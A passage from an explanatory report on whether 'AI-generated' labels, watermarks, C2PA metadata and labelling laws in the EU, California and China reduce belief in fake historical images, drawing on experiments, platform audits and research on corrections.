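| "Manipulated": altered, manipulated or fabricated | −0.27 |
| "False": reviewed by independent fact-checkers | −0.23 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Generated using artificial intelligence | −0.23* |
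| Edited or digitally altered | −0.17* |
| Could mislead people | −0.21* |
| Generated using AI and could mislead people | −0.34 |
| Edited or altered and could mislead people | −0.28 |

Every label lowered belief slightly. A random person who saw the weakest label believed the claim less than a random person who saw no label about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For the strongest label, the figure was about 60%. No group rated the claims without seeing the post, so the experiments can't show what share of the harm the labels removed.

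In the first experiment, "Manipulated" lowered belief significantly more than "AI-generated" did, possibly because its banner included the word "fabricated", which comes close to denying that the event happened. In the second, the AI label worked about as well as the statement that the picture could mislead people, so harm-based wording is not always stronger. Combining the AI and harm statements had the largest effect, though it was smaller than the sum of their separate effects (0.44).

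Participants rated the AI label as much more helpful than the "could mislead" label for understanding how the picture was made, by 0.65 standard deviations, but they still took it as a sign that the claim was untrue. Wittenberg and colleagues cite a possible explanation from Altay and Gilardi, who found that people distrusted news headlines labelled "AI-generated", even true ones, because they assumed that AI had made up the whole story.

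A German experiment found no advantage for the harm-based wording. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, showed 877 Instagram users posts labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading" and asked whether the pictured events had happened. The labels lowered belief by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. The smaller text under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, so that label was closest to the combined label that did best in the American experiment. The researchers suggest that people treat any label as a general reason for caution and don't think much about what it means.

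In other experiments, labels had no effect on belief. *It Works When It Works* reports that labels on political images led people to think humans had played a smaller part in making them, whether or not AI had been involved, but did not change how true people thought the images were. Most of the remaining experiments found that labels reduced belief, so the effect is probably real but small enough to disappear with some images or questions.

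The "AI-generated" label changed sharing even less. It lowered the stated likelihood of sharing a post by 0.04 standard deviations in the first American experiment and 0.07 in the second, and neither change was significant. The other three labels in the first experiment did reduce the stated likelihood of sharing. People may share a picture they doubt because it is funny or supports their side.

Some participants said they had missed the banner at first, although they were looking at only one post. People scrolling through a feed would presumably miss it more often.

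### True claims with AI-generated pictures

Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading posts, so their results can't show whether labels help people tell true from false or just make them doubt anything labeled. This matters because platforms also label AI-generated pictures that illustrate accurate posts.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labels made AI-generated images seem less authentic, as intended, but they also made people less likely to believe and share the posts, even when the claims were true.

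Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, and their colleagues showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025, *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*). The posts paired real or AI-generated pictures with true or false claims, with six posts for each combination. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw an "AI-generated" label on all the AI-generated pictures and only on those. The third group saw labels with deliberate mistakes: a third of the AI-generated pictures had no label, and a third of the real photographs had a false one. Participants then said whether they believed each post's claim.

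The table compares the control group with the two labelled groups combined. The first row gives the researchers' exact figures, and the second and third rows give approximate changes calculated from their overall rates.

| Picture | Claim | Share of people who believed the claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | Fell from 17.9% to 15.1% |
| AI-generated | True | Fell by roughly 4 points |
| Real photograph | False | Rose by roughly 3 points |
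| Real photograph | True | No significant change |

The labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated pictures, but more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. Overall, people believed 28% of the false claims with or without labels. They believed 43% of the true claims without labels and 41% with them.

A press release on the German science news service idw correctly says that labels reduced people's ability to tell true from false, but the decline was less than a tenth of a standard deviation and only just significant (p = 0.046). The more important result is that labels produced no overall improvement.

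The task may have limited the labels' benefit. The researchers asked participants to look for false claims, which made them suspicious, and the control group already rejected 82% of the false claims with AI-generated pictures. Someone looking at holiday photographs on Facebook is less guarded, so a label might have more effect there. The researchers also had trouble finding true posts with AI-generated pictures, so they took false posts and rewrote the captions to make them true. Those pictures may have suited their captions less well than pictures an editor would choose.

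If the results apply to history, an "AI-generated" label on the colourised photograph of the schoolchildren would make some viewers doubt that the children ever prayed before their milk. The label would replace a false belief about the colours of the cups with one about the event. Genuine photographs with false captions would not get an AI label, so people used to seeing labels on fakes might trust them slightly more. Slate's picture of Dick Cheney, for example, was genuine, but the story with it was invented.

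Disclosing AI use can also reduce trust in an archive or museum. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes 13 experiments in which Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted others less for disclosing AI use, whether or not disclosure was required. It also describes Li and Lu's finding that people responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher explained that the images protected someone's privacy than when it cited lower costs or gave a plain disclaimer. Readers still trusted publishers more when they used photographs. This loss of trust gives people who make honest historical reconstructions a reason not to label them.

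### What a missing label implies

Once some pictures carry AI labels, people may assume that unlabeled ones are genuine, which is called the implied authenticity effect. Similarly, Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that fact-check warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe the false headlines without warnings.

The CISPA results fit this explanation, since people became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with unlabelled real photographs. Another explanation, from Höltervennhoff and colleagues, is that labels may distract people. Viewers watching for AI could forget that a real photograph can also mislead if someone crops it or changes its caption.

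People also relied on labels that were often wrong. The group that saw mistaken labels was more likely than the correctly labelled group to believe both true and false claims illustrated with AI-generated pictures, because a third of those pictures had no label. Mistaken labels on real photographs had no detectable effect, but each participant saw only four of them.

Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their German experiment to measure the implied authenticity effect directly. Participants saw 12 posts, half with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures and half with real news photographs. In the two groups that saw labels, the researchers labelled only three of the six AI pictures. On a scale from 0 to 100, a label lowered a picture's apparent authenticity by about 9 points. Seeing labels on other pictures raised the apparent authenticity of an unlabelled one by about 2 points.

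Possin found that Meta had labelled 34 of 100 AI-made posts about concentration camps. If, as in the figures above, each labelled fake lost 9 points of believability and each unlabelled one gained 2, the fakes would lose about 2 points on average, compared with 9 if Meta had labelled them all. Labels would make fakes more believable on average only if platforms labelled fewer than about one in six. This assumes that unlabelled pictures gain the same amount however rare labels are. The gain probably shrinks when people see few labels, which would make an overall increase in believability less likely.

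The increase was statistically significant for real photographs (2.4 points) but not for unlabelled AI pictures (1.1 points), though the experiment was too small to show that the two increases differ. If that pattern holds, labels on fakes would slightly increase trust in the Auschwitz museum's genuine photographs. The commenters who dismiss those photographs as AI-generated may be reacting more to the number of fakes they have seen than to the labels.

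*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found the effect when only some pictures carried labels, but *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence for it.

A mistaken label on a genuine archive photograph could do more damage. Before its survey, the CISPA team held five online discussion groups with 18 people in total. One group agreed that wrongly labelled historical photographs could make people question events such as the 9/11 attacks or the Holocaust. A participant called this "another doom I haven't thought about until now", and a later version of the paper took its title from the remark.

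Half of the people in the discussion groups worried more about AI-generated images with no label than about real images mistakenly labeled as AI-generated. Of the 897 survey participants who answered a question about these two errors, 47% thought them equally bad, 34% thought a missing label worse and 17% thought a mistaken one worse. A few people in the discussion groups reasoned that a mistaken label is easier to expose when other photographs of the same event exist. Hardly any photographs exist from inside wartime Auschwitz, so a mistaken label on one of them would be harder to correct.

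### Community notes and people who want to believe the picture

Labels may also work differently depending on who seems to have written them. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation* with a representative sample of 1,018 Dutch adults. They used Grok, the AI model built into X, to make ten pictures supporting false claims. Five exaggerated the effects of climate change (one showed the Frisian Islands under water), and five attacked immigration (one showed refugees putting up tents in a public park).

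Each participant saw one picture in a simulated social media post. Some posts had an AI label ("Made with AI"), some a fact-check label, and some a community note, a correction that appears to come from other users ("Readers added context"). A control group saw the post without a label. All three labels continued with the same text, which identified the picture as AI-made and the claim as misleading. The "AI label" therefore combined a disclosure with a correction, giving more information than platforms usually do.

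The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Label | Credibility of the picture | Belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.72 | 3.07 |
| AI label | 3.50 | 2.84 |
| Fact-check | 3.46 | 2.76 |
| Community note | 3.33 | 2.69 |

Weikmann and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups. They conclude that no format worked across both topics, which is too strong because their study was too small to rule out a modest effect. The AI label lowered belief by about 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from a drop of 0.29 to a rise of 0.06, a range that includes most of the effects Wittenberg and colleagues found. Weikmann and colleagues had about 255 people in each group and would have needed about 800 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations.

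For the immigration pictures, community notes lowered belief in the false claims from 3.31 to 2.56, a significant difference of about 0.37 standard deviations. The AI label also lowered belief in these claims, but only in an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. No label clearly changed belief in the claims about climate change.

Community notes helped most among people who opposed immigration. On average, people rated an unlabelled picture 0.55 points more credible for each extra point on a seven-point scale of anti-immigration attitudes. A note roughly halved that increase. Notes also had more effect on people who distrusted professional fact-checkers, perhaps because a correction from other readers seems less like a lecture from an institution. The researchers add that people who already found the pictures credible had more room to change their minds.

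The Dutch participants who were most inclined to believe the immigration pictures responded to the labels, at least for the few minutes of the experiment. This is encouraging for historical fakes, because readers in the Slate experiment were more likely to remember an invented event when it suited their politics, and such readers might seem likely to ignore a correction. But Weikmann and colleagues tested many combinations of label, topic and attitude, so a few of their significant results may be due to chance.

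### AI labels on written messages

Experiments on text show most clearly that people can believe a label without letting it affect their judgment. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a short AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. The argument carried a label attributing it to AI, a label attributing it to a human expert, or no label.

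Readers moved an average of 9.74 points towards the argument's position on a 100-point scale. Those who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label, with a 95% interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. So the label removed at most about 18% of the message's influence. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* that 92% of participants given an author label believed the label.

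This result is better evidence of no effect than the Dutch one, because its interval is narrow. In the model of how a caption affects memory, P(believe) was above 90% while P(use) was close to zero. But readers can judge a written argument by its reasons, so they had little need for the label. In addition, about a third of the people who saw no label guessed that AI had written the text, which weakened the comparison.

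*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested an AI label on a news text with 3,861 people in Britain. The label lowered their ratings of the text's accuracy but did not change their support for the policy the text discussed. A label can therefore reduce trust in a message without reducing its influence on opinions.

In one experiment, AI labels made false posts seem more credible and correct posts less credible. Lin and Zhang, in the *Journal of Science Communication* in 2026, had 433 people in China read eight short posts about health and food, written by GPT-4 in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Half the posts repeated known rumours. Some posts had a red warning at the top that software had detected AI-generated content. Readers rated correct posts about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when they had this warning.

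Lin and Zhang suggest that the label gave the rumours some authority because people in China tend to regard AI as objective. A simpler explanation may be that the label only made readers less sure of their own judgement, which would have moved the ratings of both correct and false posts towards the middle of the scale. Lin and Zhang had chosen correct posts that scored above 3.5 for credibility in an earlier test and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. Either way, the experiment tested text, and people have less reason to regard an AI-generated photograph as objective.

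### From belief and sharing to memory

Several of these experiments had participants judge whether a pictured event had really happened. This directly measures false belief about the past. It also tests several steps from caption to memory at once, because a label can change the answer only if people notice it, believe it and use it.

Participants' answers give little evidence of what they will believe later. Wittenberg and colleagues found that the labels still had an effect after a short task between the post and the questions about belief, but they note that this can't show how the effect changes over longer periods. The warnings in Grady and colleagues' headline experiment had larger effects at first and still seemed to wear off within two weeks, so an AI label may have little effect by then.

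Belief ratings also don't show whether someone has a false memory. None of the image experiments asked participants whether they remembered the event or where they had seen the picture. People can still recollect an event after they stop believing it happened, as they did after the debriefing in Clark and Nash's experiment. A label could therefore do well on every measure in the image experiments and still leave people able to picture the scene.

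Sharing matters to memory mainly because it determines how often people see a picture. If AI labels barely reduce sharing, a fake will keep reaching new viewers, some through screenshots or cropped copies without the label. Others will see it repeatedly, and repetition tends to make claims seem truer. However, the experiments measured what people said they would share, which may differ from what they actually share.

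*The disclosure dilemma* (2025) is one of the few studies to measure what people retain from labelled content. In an experiment with 1,500 people, those who learned in advance that AI had written a public health message found it less credible and retained 17% less of its information. Perhaps they paid less attention to it. If a caption had the same effect on a fake photograph, viewers might store less of the scene in memory, so the caption could help even if they later forgot it. The same effect would be harmful with an accurate picture, because people would remember less of what it showed.

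## Do labels, watermarks and metadata reach the viewer?

Researchers testing AI labels made sure that a label appeared. On a real platform, one appears only if the person posting the picture declares that AI made it or the platform's software detects this, usually from marks that the generator left in the file. In 2026 auditors found that platforms labelled about 60% of AI-generated test uploads, but only about a third of the realistic fakes already circulating on sensitive topics. The EU, California and China now require generators to mark their output, but many historical fakes fall outside these rules.

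### What the generator puts in the file

Suppose someone uses Google's Gemini to make a fake photograph of a Berlin street in 1938. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) examined files from ten popular generators in September 2026. Gemini's files had four marks: an ordinary metadata tag, a signed record called Content Credentials, an invisible SynthID watermark and a visible logo.

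Content Credentials follow a specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects at Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the basic unit as a manifest, a set of statements about a file's origin, edits and any use of AI. A digital signature ties the statements to the file, so software can tell if someone later changes either.

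Google embeds SynthID in the picture itself, so the watermark does not depend on attached information (*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, 2026). Files from OpenAI and Runway also contained SynthID watermarks in the September test.

Files from Kling and HappyHorse had a metadata tag and a visible watermark, but no Content Credentials. Luma's two files had only a visible watermark, while the other 15 files in the sample each had at least one mark that software could read. All ten generators are widely used services, so the sample leaves out models that people run on their own computers.

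### What survives posting and copying

Platforms process uploaded pictures, which usually strips their metadata. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts and checked them again, most of the original marks were gone, except for marks such as SynthID that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools can detect.

A screenshot is a new file, so it lacks the original's metadata. It may still contain the invisible watermark, because it copies the picture. Google designed its SynthID watermark to withstand ordinary changes such as cropping and compression, though a heavily altered copy may lose it. The label a viewer sees on a post is usually not part of the picture, because the platform's app draws it on the screen.

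| Step | Signed metadata | Invisible watermark | Visible logo | Platform's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone generates the picture | Present | Present | Present | None yet |
| They post it | Usually gone from the platform's copy | Usually survives | Survives | Appears if they declare AI use or the platform detects it |
| Another user downloads it and posts it elsewhere | Gone | Usually survives | Survives | Gone, unless the new platform adds its own |
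| Another user takes a screenshot and crops it | Gone | May survive | Survives if the crop includes it | Survives if the crop includes it |

The table assumes a generator that adds every kind of mark, as Gemini does. TikTok is a partial exception to the third row because when it labels a post, it also writes the label into the file's metadata, so another platform could read it from a downloaded copy. YouTube did something similar for some test files, but Instagram and X largely did not.

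The mark most likely to survive copying is therefore invisible to people. The fake picture of the Bengali woman, for example, still carried its SynthID watermark. But the main industry standard that TikTok and YouTube publicly name is C2PA metadata, which copied pictures have usually lost.

### Platforms that read different marks

Even an intact mark does not help viewers on a platform that does not look for it. In spring 2026, Meta's AI generator wrote a tag called Digital Source Type into ordinary metadata, while OpenAI and Google put the same information inside a C2PA manifest. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, created the tag and compared how platforms handled the two methods. Instagram seemed to read the tag in ordinary metadata but not in C2PA, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both but missed Google's version of the manifest.

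As a result, Instagram recognised some of Meta's AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. A viewer who saw the same fake on two platforms could see a label on one and none on the other.

Platforms can also read a mark without showing viewers the result. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

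### How many pictures get a label?

Auditors have tested platforms by posting AI-generated pictures and videos and counting the labels that appeared. The table gives the results of three such audits.

| Audit | Posts | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 33% overall; Pinterest did best, at 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 files, on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about 33%, Instagram 14% |
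| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube | 61% overall; Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

Labelling seems to be improving, but the audits are not directly comparable. Indicator used generators from Google, Meta and OpenAI, while Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten generators and posted each file once per platform, from one account. Still, Instagram's labelling rate rose from 14% to 82%, which is too much for differences in method to fully explain. In September, Instagram labelled pictures from Google and OpenAI, whose C2PA marks it had apparently ignored in March.

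Labelling still depended on details no viewer would know. Indicator found that the device used to upload a picture could affect whether it got a label. In September, TikTok labelled everything from Gemini and Grok but nothing from OpenAI, although the OpenAI files contained Content Credentials.

Instagram and YouTube also put certain AI labels only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. This appears to be true of six of Instagram's 14 labels and one of YouTube's five in the September results. If so, only 29 of the 59 uploads (49%) had a label visible without clicking. Platforms labelled 16 of the 27 still pictures, which YouTube's test did not include, and 13 of those labels were visible without clicking.

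These tests used files fresh from the generator. To find out what happens to fakes already in circulation, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts in August 2026 and closely examined a random sample of 500. They found 400 of these by searching for words linked to public risks, such as "war" and "flood". Among the 400 were 43 realistic synthetic pictures or videos that viewers could take for genuine, and platforms had labelled 14 of them (33%). With so few fakes, the true rate for such posts could be from about 20% to 47%. Realistic fakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

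Historical fakes on Facebook probably resemble these circulating posts more than the test uploads, because pages copy pictures from one another and the pictures can come from any generator. Possin counted 34 labels on 100 AI-made posts about concentration camps, almost the same as the 33%. His count is the most relevant figure, since neither Indicator nor Rijsbosch and colleagues tested Facebook.

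The 33% applies only to posts in which the researchers found clear signs of synthetic content, so it may leave out the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they had judged genuine or unclear carried a platform's AI label. Software can evidently catch some fakes that experts miss, but nobody knows what share of those it labels.

Fakes were much more likely to have labels if the researchers had found them by searching for terms such as "deepfake" or "madewithai". People who use such terms are presumably more willing to declare AI use and less likely to post a copy without its marks. On Instagram and TikTok, the people posting had applied roughly 40% of the AI labels. Instagram asks them to declare realistic AI video and audio but not still images, so that rule doesn't require anyone to disclose an invented photograph of 1943. Meta says it still labels images when its systems detect AI.

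The platforms' official reports do not give a better figure. Large platforms must record their moderation decisions in an EU database, but users of the database cannot filter for decisions to add an AI label.

### Do viewers notice the label?

There are few published figures on how many people notice an AI label while scrolling through a feed. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), researchers tracked people's eyes and brain activity as they looked at labelled faces, and concluded that a label's placement determines where viewers direct their attention. But a laboratory participant who looks at one face at a time will probably notice more than someone scrolling through Instagram.

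The best substitute for a direct measure of how many viewers notice labels is Nash's pilot, in which 84% of volunteers could repeat the gist of a prominent note on a doctored photograph. If 33% of fakes have a label and 84% of viewers notice it, labels could remove at most about 27% of the harm, even if everyone who noticed one believed it, took it into account and never forgot it. On Instagram, where 60% of the AI labels in the large sample were directly visible, the limit would be about 16% if nobody opened the descriptions.

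Both limits are probably too high, because a platform's label is usually smaller than Nash's note and competes with everything else on the screen. The logos that generators put on pictures are no better. Of the 31 posts Rijsbosch and colleagues found with a visible mark or text about AI in the picture itself, 14 had only a small Gemini symbol in the bottom right corner. Someone who has never used Gemini would have no reason to read that symbol as "AI-generated".

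### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It imposes separate duties on the companies that supply generators and on the people and organisations that use them professionally.

Suppliers must mark AI-generated or substantially altered images in a form that software can read and make a detection tool available, but they need not add a visible caption. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), it is enough for people to get clear information when they decide to check a picture's origin. A viewer who never thinks to check may therefore not learn that AI made or altered the picture.

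An amending law later postponed this duty until 2 December 2026 for generators that were on the market before 2 August (Council of the EU, 2026). The audits in August and September 2026 took place before the new deadline, so platforms may soon have more marks to read.

Professional users must visibly disclose any "deep fake" they make, and they got no extension. Under the guidelines, they cannot rely on the supplier's hidden mark. Viewers must be able to perceive the disclosure without special tools, no later than when they first see the picture. Research on witnesses and misleading accounts suggests that this is the right moment for a warning, but viewers may still forget it.

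The definition of a deep fake covers invented history. A picture qualifies if it resembles people, places or events that exist or could plausibly have existed, and if it would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission includes scenes that evoke historical events. A realistic portrait of Hannelore Kaufmann, who never existed, would count, but an AI-generated cartoon of a historical event would not.

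The disclosure rules do not exempt historical works as such. Creators of evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works have a lighter duty and may disclose the use of AI in a way that does not spoil the work. If a work is both creative and informative, the standard rule applies. The Commission says that realistic AI-generated Holocaust videos on social media, for example, do not qualify for the lighter duty. Documentaries may or may not qualify, depending on the case. A film with real actors in front of an AI-generated ancient city is not a deep fake, so neither rule applies.

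The rules require a mark on some restored photographs but not others. The Commission counts converting a black-and-white picture to colour as standard editing, which suppliers need not mark, but they must mark a substantial change to a face. The colour version of the 1944 photograph of praying schoolchildren also has altered faces, so whether it needs a mark would depend on how much the AI changed them.

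The EU rule does not require disclosure from someone acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The Commission's examples include individuals who make deep fakes and share them on social media. This exempts many people who post deep fakes, but not those who regularly earn money this way. The creators in Pakistan who profited from Meta's payments for Holocaust images seem to count as professionals. Being outside the EU does not exempt them if they expect people in the EU to see their pictures, but a European regulator would have trouble enforcing the rule against them.

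Platforms that only host other people's pictures have no duty under Article 50, though the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society and lists prominent marking of deceptive synthetic images as one possible measure. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this is an expectation, not a direct obligation. EU law therefore requires the image generator's supplier to mark the Berlin picture but does not clearly require Facebook to show a caption based on that mark.

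The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Companies can follow the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026), which the Commission has assessed as adequate for showing compliance. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, suppliers who sign the code promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can. The code also encourages them to let users add a visible label directly.

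The code offers professional users an optional EU icon in three variants. A common icon could make labels easier to recognise, since platforms now use different words and put them in different places. But viewers would have to learn what the icon means.

### California, China and other places

Other governments have divided the work differently. The table compares the main rules for images under EU law, California's AI Transparency Act and China's 2025 Measures on labelling AI-generated content.

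| Rule | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images covered | AI-generated or substantially altered | From generators with more than a million monthly users | From generators offered to the public in China |
| Hidden mark | Suppliers must add one | Suppliers must add one | Suppliers must add one |
| Visible caption | Professional users must add one to deep fakes | Suppliers must offer users the option | Suppliers must add one to realistic images, and platforms must label AI images they detect |
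| Art and history | Lighter disclosure for evidently artistic or fictional work | No general exemption, but the act leaves out products such as films and games whose content users do not generate | No separate exemption |

California's act took effect on 2 August 2026. The only mark it requires is hidden, so at first it does little for someone scrolling past a fake. Suppliers must also offer a free tool for checking whether their system made a picture. An amendment, AB 853, extends the duties to large platforms from 1 January 2027. Platforms will have to detect standard provenance data in what people post and give users a way to see it, and they may not knowingly strip it. This addresses the loss at upload that Rijsbosch and colleagues found, but an interface that shows provenance on request is not the same as a caption on the picture.

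China's Measures have applied since 1 September 2025 and place the most responsibility on platforms. When a platform finds an AI tag in a file's metadata, it must add a prominent notice. If there is no tag but the user declares the picture AI-generated, the notice must tell viewers that it may be. If the platform finds only traces of AI, it must label the picture as suspected AI-generated. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. They can ask a supplier for a copy without the visible label, but they then become responsible for labelling it, and the supplier must keep a record for at least six months.

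The graded notices are more accurate than a single label because they distinguish a recorded origin from a guess, but they are also harder to interpret. The experiments on labels don't show whether people interpret "suspected" correctly, and they may treat it as a weaker version of "fake".

Indicator lists India, South Korea and Vietnam among the places with new or forthcoming rules on AI labels. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires a clear notice on realistic synthetic images and allows a less intrusive one for artistic works, much as the EU does.

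### Pictures that the rules miss

Open-weight generators, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, leave a large gap in marking. The EU exempts most free and open-source AI from the AI Act, but not from Article 50. However, the Commission treats a model as a component rather than a complete AI system, so a company that publishes only a model for others to build into their own software has no duty to mark its output, although the Commission encourages it to build in marking. Someone who runs such a model at home for personal use has no duty to disclose either. So a fake 1938 photograph could lawfully reach Facebook without any mark for the platform to read.

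California law comes closer to covering this case. From 2027, it will bar websites from knowingly offering downloads of generators that do not add the required hidden disclosures. The rule will not affect copies people have already downloaded.

Pictures made before the EU's marking duty are another gap, because no new rule can add watermarks to copies already online. They include the portraits that the Auschwitz museum complained about in May 2025. Platforms can still label old posts if they detect AI by other means. Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on posts from every period they studied, and YouTube's labelling of new uploads rose sharply after it introduced its own detection system in May 2026. But such systems make mistakes, and YouTube lets users remove labels based only on its own detection.

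Article 50 also does not cover photographs doctored by hand. Nash's graphic artist could add riot police to the torch relay today without having to disclose it under the AI Act. The Digital Services Act is broader and covers deceptive images made with any tool. Neither law requires an AI label on a genuine photograph with an invented story.

### Signing genuine archive photographs

Provenance metadata can also help authenticate real photographs. An archive that scans a 1943 print could attach Content Credentials that name the archive, give the date of the scan and list later edits, such as cropping. Camera makers already do something similar for new pictures. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera with Content Credentials built in.

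If someone dismissed an archive's photograph as AI-generated, the archive could point to a signed record that the file came from its own scanner. A viewer could also compare the signed scan with an altered copy, such as a colour version with different faces. Both uses would help the Auschwitz museum.

A signed provenance record covers only the file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes provenance, a file's history, from authenticity, which includes whether a picture truthfully represents real events. If an archive unknowingly scanned a staged photograph or a forged print, its signature would be valid but the picture would still mislead. Viewers would still have to trust the archive's historians to judge whether the picture is truthful.

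Missing credentials don't show whether an image is real, because most photographs already online have none and a genuine scan usually loses its credentials when someone posts it. If viewers learned to expect credentials on real photographs, they might wrongly reject many that lack them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends treating credentials as evidence when they are present and drawing no conclusion when they are absent.

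An archive also needs a way to correct platforms' labelling mistakes. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, had an appeal process for human-made work wrongly labelled as AI-generated. Most of the known Holocaust fakes have spread on other platforms.

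## What works better than a bare caption?

An "AI-generated" caption tells viewers how a picture was made, but not which details are false or what really happened. Corrections that add this information protect people better. The best evidence involving history comes from an experiment with Hollywood films, in which a precise warning still helped students a week later. In another study, people who had received a full explanation of a deception reported fewer false memories of invented news six months later, though some remained. There is much less evidence about preventing harm at the source, for example by publishing drawings instead of realistic images.

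| Measure | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| Correction that gives the true version | Memory for history after a week; reasoning about news reports after minutes |
| Plain "false" label on a claim | Belief within minutes; memory for the label after a week |
| Genuine picture beside the fake | Only related effects on witnesses' memory |
| Reminder when people recall the event | Witnesses' memory |
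| Full debriefing | Memory and belief, up to six months later |
| Drawing or stylised reconstruction | Only related effects on belief and memory |

### Saying what really happened

Students in Johnson and Seifert's study kept blaming paint and gas for the warehouse fire after learning that the closet had been empty. The false detail influenced them less when the correction also gave evidence of another cause, arson. A replacement does not always work, as the minibus experiment showed.

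Those experiments measured reasoning about fictional events. *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* (2009), by Andrew Butler and three colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis, tested memory for real history. Students read accurate texts and watched clips from popular films on the same topics. Each clip agreed with the text on some points and contradicted it on one. In *The Last Samurai*, for example, American soldiers train the Japanese army to put down a rebellion, but Japan really hired French advisers.

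The two experiments involved 108 students and clips from nine films, according to Live Science's *Students Recall More Hollywood than History*. Before each clip, students received no warning, a general warning that such films can be inaccurate, or a specific one. The specific warning described the mistake and corrected it, according to The Learning Scientists' *Benefits and Perils of Using Movies in Education* (2016). A week later, students answered questions about the texts.

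When the film agreed with the text, students who watched the clip recalled about 50% more than those who only read the text. When the two conflicted, students gave the film's version up to half the time. The general warning did not help. Butler said in Washington University in St. Louis' *Historical movies help students learn* that the specific warning "completely negated" the misleading effect, but the published abstract reports only a substantial reduction.

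Students had to recall what the text said, so those who gave the film's version were misremembering the text. They did so even though nobody would mistake *The Last Samurai* for footage of the 1870s, so knowing that a scene is a reconstruction evidently does not stop people from absorbing its details.

The result supports captions that correct the false history as well as disclose that the image is generated or altered. The caption for the girl on the tricycle would read "AI-generated. No Hannelore Kaufmann from Berlin died at Auschwitz at 13." The torch relay caption would say that an artist added the protesters and riot police, and that the relay passed with little disruption.

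Facebook users would probably benefit less than Butler's students, who had also read the correct version in a text. The experiment does not show whether the benefit came from pointing out the mistake or from supplying the truth, because the specific warning did both. A fuller caption also takes much more work than a bare one, since software can detect a watermark but a person has to research the event.

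Asking viewers to find the mistakes themselves is easier but seems to work badly. In a later study, also titled *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning*, students told to watch for inaccuracies in the clips absorbed as much misinformation as students who weren't.

### A plain "false"

In Guo and colleagues' experiment with AI-generated pictures, average belief in false headlines fell by about half after a shorter correction. Participants saw each headline beside the words "this headline is FALSE" or "this headline is TRUE".

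The drop may overstate how much people's beliefs changed. The instructions told them to rate the headlines using the corrections they had just read, so the ratings partly measure whether they had read and accepted the label.

The researchers also tested memory for the corrections a week later, on a scale where 5 meant no recollection and 10 meant complete confidence in the right answer. Their statistical model implies an average of about 7.5 for the false headlines. People who had believed a headline more strongly at first remembered its correction less well. The model implies a score of about 6.5 for someone who had fully believed the headline and about 8.1 for someone who had rejected it outright. Neither the realism of a picture nor its apparent strength as evidence affected how well people remembered the correction.

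The headline warnings in Grady and colleagues' experiment did worse, as their effect seemed to wear off within two weeks. But Guo and colleagues asked people to recall what the corrections had said, while Grady's participants rated how accurate each headline was. Someone can remember a correction when asked about it but not think of it otherwise.

Paying attention to the picture helped a little, even without a correction. A separate group of 150 people, who rated the headlines without first judging the pictures, believed the false ones slightly more (4.41 versus 4.14). The gain was only about an eighth of what the corrections achieved, but judging the pictures barely changed belief in the true headlines.

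### Showing the original

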